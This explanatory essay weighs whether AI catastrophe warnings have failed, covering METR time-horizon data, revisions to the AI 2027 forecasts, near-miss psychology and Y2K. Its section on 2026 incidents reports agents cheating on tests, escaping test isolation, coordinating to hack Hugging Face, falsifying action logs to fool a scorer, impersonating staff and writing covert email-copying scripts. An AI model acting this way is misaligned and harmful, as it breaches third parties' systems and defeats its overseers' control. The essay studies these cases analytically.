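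The figures at the top of that range are very rough. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on five and estimated the rest. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which led Lee to doubt whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating.

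In November METR staff published new measurements of models on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that performance on tasks a computer can check was still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

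Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses AI companies' internal data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which he relies on, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. At those rates, the task length at which agents succeed half the time in real research would be roughly two or three hours, far below the 16 hours on METR's chart.

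By either measure, frontier models became much more capable in 2026, so the safety of older models doesn't settle whether the newest ones are safe. But if Naam is right about the size of the improvement, the newest systems are more like their predecessors than METR's chart suggests, and the lack of catastrophes so far is more relevant to them.

A time horizon also doesn't measure danger, and nobody knows which horizon would be dangerous. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has trouble even with the simpler question of how long a horizon AI would need to take over all coding at a leading company. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that no finite horizon may be enough. If people who warn of AI risk reply that the dangerous level is higher but can't say where it is, their reply is hard to check.

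### A warning that can always be postponed

Sceptics can object that, however harmless the next model turns out to be, the warner can still say that the dangerous one is yet to come. The warner then never loses credibility over a mistaken prediction, and listeners never find out whether the warning was correct.

In 2025 this seemed a fair description of events to some officials. Sriram Krishnan (not Rohit Krishnan), a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "timelines keep expanding", a remark quoted in Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*. He also called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do whatever people can do) "effectively proven wrong". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* includes this exchange in its introduction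 to interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance.

Russell is right that a quiet 2025 is consistent with expecting dangerous AI within fifty years. But if the case for worrying doesn't depend on a near date, anyone who wants an emergency halt this year needs a further argument that dangerous AI is coming soon, and that argument could be wrong.

Under probability theory, if seeing an event would raise someone's credence in a claim, not seeing it must lower that credence, at least slightly. So anyone who would treat a serious AI accident as confirmation of AI risk has to count years without one as slight evidence against it. Postponing the predicted danger is unfair if it ignores that evidence.

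The same rule applies to dates. Suppose that in 2025 someone gives a 30% chance that AI able to overpower humanity arrives by the end of 2027, a 40% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2035 (5% for each year), and a 30% chance that it comes later or never. Their median date is the end of 2031. If 2027 ends without such an AI, they should remove the first 30% and scale up the rest. Their median then moves to the end of 2034, although they have learned only that it hasn't happened yet. Moving the date back therefore doesn't prove bad faith. But their probability for "later or never" also has to rise, from 30% to 43%. Someone who moves the date but stays exactly as sure as before hasn't made this second change, and the sceptic's objection applies to them in full.

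### Smaller harms should come first

Sceptics also have an answer that doesn't depend on dates. They can grant that the most dangerous systems don't exist yet and still draw a conclusion from the record. If danger grows with capability, it shouldn't jump from nothing to extinction in one step. A model half as good at cyberattacks as the one people fear should already be causing some partial or bungled attacks, and there should be near misses too. Years without serious harm from very capable models would therefore be evidence about the next model as well.

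This is probably the better of the two answers, because it implies what people who warned of catastrophe should have expected to see by now. It works best for dangers that come in degrees, such as crime, sabotage and accidents. People who warn of those should expect smaller cases first and should worry less if none appear, though some had appeared by 2026.

The absence of small harms is weaker evidence against a deliberate takeover. An AI system that wanted power and understood its position would have a reason to behave until it could win, so the harm might come late and all at once. This argument is coherent, but because it explains away the absence of small harms, anyone who relies on it should offer sceptics some other test that it could fail.

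In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the obviousness of the model's cheating somewhat reassuring, according to The Decoder, since people who can spot it would probably spot something worse. METR added that it might worry more about future models with far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to hide them. Cheating can be evidence of bad tendencies while its visibility can be evidence that monitoring works, so not every result supports the warnings, though a sceptic could understandably think that it does. A fall in observed cheating could also mean that OpenAI had trained its models better. METR would need some way to tell an honest model from one that hides its cheating, perhaps by testing whether the model still cheats when all the evidence available to it suggests that nobody is monitoring it.

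### How the dates in *AI 2027* moved

*AI 2027* is the best-documented case of a forecast whose dates moved. Alexander summarised it on Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the forecast, coding agents would become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI would pass the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence would follow by early 2028.

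AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote later in 2025 that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer still. An OpenAI employee replied, "Bro what." The authors' median forecasts had indeed been later than 2027, but the mockery was partly deserved because they had put 2027 in the title, and most people read only the title.

A new forecasting model at the end of 2025 gave much later dates. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, reports that the new forecast was for AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and for superintelligence to arrive around 2034. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, said that many people had lengthened their timelines that year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

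*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier again, mainly because METR's time horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as previously assumed. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. An "automated coder" is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a later milestone, at which the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

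| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last jump followed a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would be five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Anthropic had reported in its September system card that it saw no sustained doubling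 of its progress attributable to AI, and the speed-up implied by METR's estimates is still slightly short of a doubling.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced them, including the analysis of what might slow the process down.

#### The authors' own grading

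In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. They estimated in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, they thought it was "more like 75%".

The results were mixed. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. The authors also acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared. Coding time horizons were growing at about two-thirds of the pace shown on that graph, but almost exactly as fast as their actual model had implied.

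They graded their own predictions, but their choice of method is some evidence that they weren't flattering themselves. In February, averaging over all the predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. They averaged over categories instead, which gave the lower figure, and they explained why. The grading covers test scores, money and computing power, so it can't show whether AI would kill nearly everyone in 2030, which is the part that made the scenario famous.

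### Telling revision from evasion

A reasonable test for a revised forecast date has three parts. The forecaster must have stated the original claim before the evidence came in. They must name the evidence that changed the date, so that others can judge whether the change was justified. And that evidence must have been capable of moving the date either earlier or later.

*AI 2027* mostly passes. It gave dates and numbers in advance, and its forecast dates moved further away in 2025 and closer in 2026, with reasons given for each change. It is weakest at naming the evidence behind those changes. In April Kokotajlo cut one important requirement for an automated coder, the time horizon that AI would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Outsiders can't do much with that explanation, and they can't inspect the redacted parts of the METR report.

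In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made in January. She had predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Opus 4.5, the leading model when she made her forecast, was at about five. In March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too low. She also acknowledged that the true figure for Opus 4.6 could be as low as 5.3 hours, so a critic could use her own post to argue that she overreacted to a noisy measurement.

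Passing the test shows that a forecaster is honest, not that the forecast is accurate. Less than three months before the November update, even the fastest of the *AI 2027* team's forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's estimate implied below 4%. Events that unlikely do happen, but the more natural reading, which the team shares, is that the model was wrong. The team's dates have also moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and back in about a year and a half, so it is sensible to treat each new date as the middle of a very wide range.

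The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a different view of the forecasters' mistakes: "Past predictive failures are not what is important. What matters is what happens next." He complains that they should have shortened their timelines months earlier, on evidence that was already public. He may be right, but people outside the field have few ways to judge a new forecast except by checking earlier ones. His practical advice allows for error more than his statement does, since he tells people to prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving.

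Sceptics should face the same test. Claims that AGI had been "proven wrong" in 2025 came around the time of GPT-5's disappointing launch, and anyone who counted that one release as evidence against the warnings should count the faster progress of 2026 as evidence for them. Naam meets this test better, because he credits METR and *AI 2027* with many accurate predictions and names the data that he thinks count against them. He also says that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening, which will be clearly wrong if OpenAI's agents start to catch up with METR's chart.

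### The comparison with doomsday cults

Some critics think the problem lies in the psychology of the people who warn about AI. Issues & Insights called its editorial on Coxon "The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman". *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous study by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. Observers working for the psychologists joined the group under false pretences. No flood came, and according to the book, the believers became more committed and began to seek converts. If people react to failed prophecies this way, then the confidence of people who warn about AI after a decade without catastrophe is no evidence that they are right, because they would be just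 as confident if they were wrong.

The study now looks unreliable. In a 2025 article, *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed archive papers to argue that its central claims are false. By his account, the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due, and afterwards it soon broke up and Martin recanted. He also found that the researchers had interfered heavily with the group, with Riecken posing as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the group usually cited as an example of believers doubling down came closer to giving up its beliefs.

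People sometimes cling to failed beliefs, and the comparison could still be fair to some of those who warn about AI. The interviews in Obsolete offer a little evidence both ways. Most of the people interviewed had lengthened their timelines slightly over the previous year, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, said "Thank God we have more time". His relief is unlike the reaction attributed to Martin's followers, who are supposed to have responded to disappointment by recruiting. But the interviewees remained as committed as ever to the view that AGI would be extremely dangerous, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether any of them had also become less sure that AGI would come at all.

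### Claims that can still fail

The easiest way to answer the complaint that AI warnings can never be proven wrong is to list some that can. In 2023, Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. The Irish Times reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AIs could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year. In November, according to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace.

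| Claim | Who made it | When time runs out | What could leave it unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swarm of AIs could be capable of taking over the internet | Amodei, September 2026 | September 2027 | It is about capability, so the lack of a takeover won't settle it |
| AIs could take over in 6 to 12 months | Christiano, November 2026 | November 2027 | He said only that it could happen; companies might pause |
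| A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | The *AI 2027* authors, November 2026 | End of 2027 | A deliberate slowdown |
| It would be surprising to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | thezvi, November 2026 | End of 2028 | A deliberate slowdown |
| If no AI able to disempower humanity appears within ten years, the charge of crying wolf will be fair | The writer who asked Twitter for failed predictions, early 2025 | Early 2035 | Disagreement about what such an AI could do |
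| AI smarter than people will arrive in 5 to 20 years | Hinton, 2023 | 2043 | Disagreement about what counts as smarter |

Most of these predictions are about what AI will be able to do, and a sceptic might say the list is therefore less impressive than it looks, since a superhuman AI researcher could arrive on time and harm nobody. But the timing reply also depends on capability, because it is that no catastrophe has happened because the dangerous systems didn't exist. If those systems arrive and years still pass without a catastrophe, that explanation will no longer be available.

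The forecast for 2027 is the most useful one to watch, because it is close and fairly precise. Its weak point is the exception for a "substantial deliberate slowdown". Several people on both sides want or expect companies to slow down, and if some companies pause for a few months, the two sides will disagree about whether the forecast still counts. The forecasters could prevent most of that argument by saying now how long a pause must last and how many companies must join it. If 2027 ends with no such researcher and no such pause, they should choose a later date and also become less sure that such a researcher is coming at all.

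## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 bear out earlier warnings

Step 3 of the argument from failed warnings, that nothing like the predicted catastrophe has happened, still holds. But sceptics often claim more. Jones's "none of that has come to pass" also covered loss of control. In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by acting on a computer, had broken into the systems of organisations that nobody had asked them to access.

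### The incidents

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software weaknesses, and it meant them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. By 19 July they had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

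Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

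Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed, and that a Hugging Face engineer noticed the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

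The outside investigation was limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the breach, so most of what the public knows about the damage comes from the two companies involved.

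Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes four breaches that Anthropic disclosed, three on 30 July and one in September, all from tests it had mistakenly connected to the internet. One model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed. Another reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third got into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

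It also emerged in September that an OpenAI agent doing research had hacked Australia's Medicare portal. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* calls the portal a national healthcare database. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists Meta as a third company whose agents left a test and reached an outside organisation, but the evidence for the Meta case is thinner than for the others.

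In October, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, told agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them not to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the real problems. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of real Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up. When Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the site, some agents got back to the original. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch relied on Trajectory Labs to identify the model and didn't check this independently.

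Two more cases came to light in November. *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, from the developer-tools company WorkOS, traces a breach on that date to a security researcher whose agent had escaped its test environment. The agent had taken customer data, which the researcher reports having deleted. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

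People directed other AI-assisted attacks. The WorkOS researcher was using ARTEX, a free program for testing security with AI agents, and criminals and spies have used it too. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days and gained enough access to act inside at least nine. Such attacks support warnings that AI would help attackers, but they are not evidence that AI will escape human control.

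### What partial fulfilment requires

A warning of catastrophe can be partly right, much as a hurricane forecast is partly right if a tropical storm arrives. But without some limits, any computer fault could vindicate any warning. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- The warning came first and described something more definite than trouble with computers.
- The event happened for roughly the reason that the warner gave.
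- People who rejected the warning would not have expected the event.
- The event did real harm of the predicted kind, even if on a much smaller scale.

If an event meets only the first three, it supports the warning's description of how AI behaves, but not the claim that this behaviour is dangerous. A harmful event that meets only the last has no particular bearing on the warning.

### What earlier writers predicted

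In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would need to program any of this in. Access and resources help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal well enough has a reason to seek them.

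This fits part of the July attack closely. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did it to pass a test. One agent noted in its written reasoning that Hugging Face was an unrelated service and that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then set this aside to pursue its goal. OpenAI also found agents collecting credentials and access that had no use in their own tasks but might help the group.

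Other parts of Omohundro's prediction fit the incidents badly. Wijk and colleagues don't include self-copying or resistance to being switched off among their main findings. They describe agents that risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their own runs, to get information for the other agents. Omohundro instead expected a machine to protect itself, because it can't reach its goal if it stops running.

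Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the same reasoning about resources and introduced the term "treacherous turn" for a takeover by an AI that behaves well until it can win. The July agents, by contrast, misbehaved while people could still stop them, and wrote their plans in text that OpenAI could read. Some falsified the record of their actions to deceive the automated scorer. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries, though the ones the investigators saw were all small tests. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

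The earlier work that best matches the incidents claimed the least about how bad things would get. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author was Dario Amodei, discussed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that shuts off its vision so that it won't see any mess. The paper was about accidents and did not forecast a catastrophe. OpenAI traces the July attack to reward hacking, and recalls a boat-racing program from a decade ago that circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

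OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced it. The model could have sought access out of a habit learned in training, which is a more ordinary explanation than it working out that access is useful for any goal. Such a habit may also be easier to fix. Both explanations could be true, since a model can learn from repeated reward what Omohundro thought it would work out by reasoning.

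| Incident in 2026 | Harm reported | How specific the match is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Private data and credentials taken | Close to Omohundro on break-ins and to the 2016 paper on cheating; poor on self-preservation |
| Anthropic's four breaches, disclosed July to September | Personal data read or downloaded, records deleted, malicious package installed | Loose; at least one model seems to have pursued its assigned task against the wrong target |
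| Medicare portal, reported September | Unauthorised access | Moderate on break-ins; motive unclear |
| Meta, reported September | An outside organisation's systems reached | Too little detail to judge |
| Gemini agents and Epoch AI, October | No private data accessed | Close on behaviour, but the testers set out to provoke it |
| WorkOS, October | Customer data taken, then reportedly deleted | Loose; the agent was a tool built for attacking |
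| OpenAI email scripts, disclosed November | None | Loose; OpenAI suspects a side effect of training |

The July attack meets the first two conditions fairly well and the fourth on a small scale. The third is harder to judge. By 2026 everyone in the field, including people who think extinction is a fantasy, knew that models cheat on tests, so cheating alone shouldn't have surprised anyone. But few people who regard AI as an ordinary tool would have expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack on another company over several days. It is fair to say the attack partly fulfils the warning that goal-directed AI would exceed its authority. The other incidents are weaker evidence, either because they match the warning less closely or because people pushed the agents towards the behaviour.

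### What each side sees in them

Stuart Russell, speaking in Delhi in November, said that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events". He added that these have so far been in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets. Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last such warning. OpenAI also calls the attack a warning shot.

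Their best evidence is how readily the agents joined in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. A few refused, and some took action to stop private data from getting out. In the October tests, agents apparently running on Google's model also set up a message board and swapped methods of attack, which suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents, including some in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

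Sceptics see the same cases as badly run tests. Anthropic connected its models to the internet by mistake. Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task and admitted that its procedures had been poor. WorkOS acknowledged its own security failings. ITPro writes that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were escaping. An OpenAI team had seen some of this behaviour in late May.

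OpenAI has since found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software its customers get. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. If so, known precautions would probably have prevented most of the damage, which fits Krishnan's account of engineers fixing faults as they build. But OpenAI reached these conclusions afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and it has an interest in defending its own system.

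The sceptics' reading explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they tried. A program with an ordinary bug doesn't search the internet for another company's passwords. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had, meaning that the agents' aims were at fault as well as the barriers around them. But OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, removed many of their safeguards and unknowingly given some of them tasks with no solution. Their behaviour is good evidence of how AI acts under pressure in a hacking test, but weaker evidence of how it acts when doing office work.

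The frequency of this behaviour is also hard to estimate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, so the 700 attackers were a small minority. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Cross. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The July attack drew attention to the subject, which may have increased reporting. People were also using more agents, so the count could rise even if each agent had become safer.

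Sceptics are right that none of this comes close to extinction. An AI that threatened everyone would need some means of killing people on a huge scale and would have to keep going after people tried to stop it. The July agents showed neither. They were trying to pass an exam, and many of their runs ended on 12 July.

### Why near misses are ambiguous

The July attack did some harm, but it was also a near miss because it could have done serious harm and did not. A near miss shows that a hazard exists, since the dangerous process started, but also that something stopped the process before it became a disaster. People tend to notice the first fact if they already fear the hazard and the second if they trust the safeguards.

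A near miss is more reassuring if a safeguard stopped it than if luck did, because the safeguard will probably work again. In July the barrier around the agents failed, and nobody at OpenAI was monitoring those tests with the tools that would have caught the agents. Hugging Face's AI-based detection system did work. Part of the attack faded because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The damage was also limited because the agents were looking for clues about an exam. Their training may have contributed to this mild aim, but no safeguard made them choose it.

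A long run of near misses without a disaster limits how dangerous each one can be. If each of 44 independent incidents had a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, the chance that none did would be 64%. At 10% each, it would be only about 1%. METR's 44 cases are not independent, and some of them, such as faked results, could hardly have become disasters. Still, they fit much better with such incidents usually being minor than with each one nearly ending in disaster.

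People tend to take too much comfort from near misses, even when they know the odds. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They gave participants a story about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners, for example by not investigating a possible design flaw. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but either the mission went well, the flaw caused a problem and luck saved the spacecraft, or the same problem destroyed it. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and more harshly after the loss.

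In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might disable it. Those who learned that the rover had come through such weather before were more willing to drive. In 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found the same pattern with hurricanes. People who read that a home had escaped earlier storms by chance were less likely to buy flood insurance. A similar history made people less likely to evacuate, even when the researchers told them the probability of damage.

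In further experiments, published in 2012, the same three researchers found that people took more precautions when the story drew attention to how close the disaster had come, for example by mentioning a tree that had crushed a neighbour's car. So calling an incident a "warning shot" may change how people respond to it, whether or not the label is accurate.

These results don't show that people who feel calmer after the incidents of 2026 are making a mistake. Participants in the evacuation experiment knew the chance of damage, so having avoided damage before gave them no new information about it. But nobody knows the chance that an escaped AI agent will do serious harm, and each harmless escape is slight evidence that the chance is low. It would still be a mistake to treat those escapes as if the agents had never got out.

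### What is left of step 3

The incidents refute the claim that warnings about AI have no substance. Anyone who said in 2025 that AI agents would break into other people's systems on their own initiative only in science fiction was wrong. Jones's "none" is also too strong if it covers loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel on AI, which reported in September, defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. For several days in July, OpenAI neither directed nor constrained its agents. It began to shut down the tests once it noticed, which is an important difference from the loss of control that Bostrom described.

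Mueller and Issues & Insights can still say that no AI catastrophe has occurred, and it would be misleading to answer them with a list of stolen credentials. Warnings of extinction depend on several further steps, including far more capable systems, harmful aims that last beyond one task, and the failure of every attempt to stop them. The July attack is evidence about an early step. It should raise the estimated probability of the whole sequence somewhat, but by much less than it raises the probability of that step alone.

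If the sceptics are right that poor isolation and missing monitoring caused these incidents, the incidents should become much rarer, relative to the number of agents in use, as companies install the safeguards OpenAI has described. It will be much harder to call them ordinary security failures if agents keep breaking out of well-monitored tests at a similar rate.

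## Harms that may have been averted because of the warning

Step 4 of the argument from failed warnings is that no catastrophe happened because the people who gave the warnings overestimated the danger. Those people often reply that it didn't happen because somebody listened. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under heavy lorries. The council closes it, replaces the cracked girders and reopens it, and ten years later the bridge is still standing. People who never saw the cracked girders now think the engineer was an alarmist.

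An engineer who was wrong could give the same reply. The bridge would also be standing if the old girders had been sound, so its survival can't prove either the engineer or the sceptic right. To settle the matter, somebody has to examine the old girders or check the condition of a similar bridge that nobody repaired.

### The year 2000 problem

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, and many of their programs were still running in the 1990s. On 1 January 2000, such a program might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, expiry dates or interest, or stop working.

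Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work for several years, recalls in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) fears that power and water supplies would fail and bank records would vanish. The economist Edward Yardeni advised readers of *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) to "Prepare for the worst. Hope for the best." The gloomiest forecasts concerned embedded systems, the small processors inside lifts, factory controls and power stations, because nobody knew how many of them relied on the date.

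Some officials were more careful. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it "cannot predict what will occur on January 1, 2000", because the data didn't exist. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, said just after the date change that in early 1998 he had expected "the world as we knew it" to end if nobody did more work. His warning was conditional, and people then did a great deal more work.

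Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K work cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives estimates for the United States from about $100 billion to $225 billion. Thomas puts the world total at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits the evidence for it is poor.

#### What the repairs prevented

Engineers could test for the year 2000 bug by turning a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. A Swedish utility tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down a nuclear reactor. A shutdown is a fairly safe way for a reactor to fail, but several shutdowns on the same January night could have caused serious power cuts. According to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the Ministry of Defence found more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about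 1,700 of them critical. It had to fix 35% and do major work on 18%.

Some faults were not fixed in time. As Thomas recounts, nine British hospitals used a program that began to miscalculate women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told that they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

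The Y2K fault was real and could hurt people. The Senate committee judged the spending on repairs necessary. The director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up to coordinate the work, said that millions of people had "averted that crisis". But the committee and the director had both urged the repairs, so they had an incentive to think them worthwhile. The Center also conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

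#### The places that did little

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, examined countries and organisations that had done little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Most people who wanted a serious effort thought it did too little even on those. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, as did many small firms and schools in the English-speaking world. A British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. In effect, it predicted that unprepared countries would fare worse, but they did not, and the small firms and schools reopened with few problems.

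The British government counted 86% of small and medium-sized firms as ready. If that rate applied to the 250,000 firms with 10 to 249 employees, about 35,000 of them were not ready. A problem that could bring down an economy should have done visible damage to a group of that size.

Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted this. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers were already handling dates in 2000. Gartner, a consulting firm, estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs. Fear about embedded systems was also fading by then. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but tests in late 1999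 suggested that only 0.001% would.

Defenders of the repairs argue, among other things, that unprepared countries used fewer computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that if the usual account were right, countries with older systems should have had more trouble.

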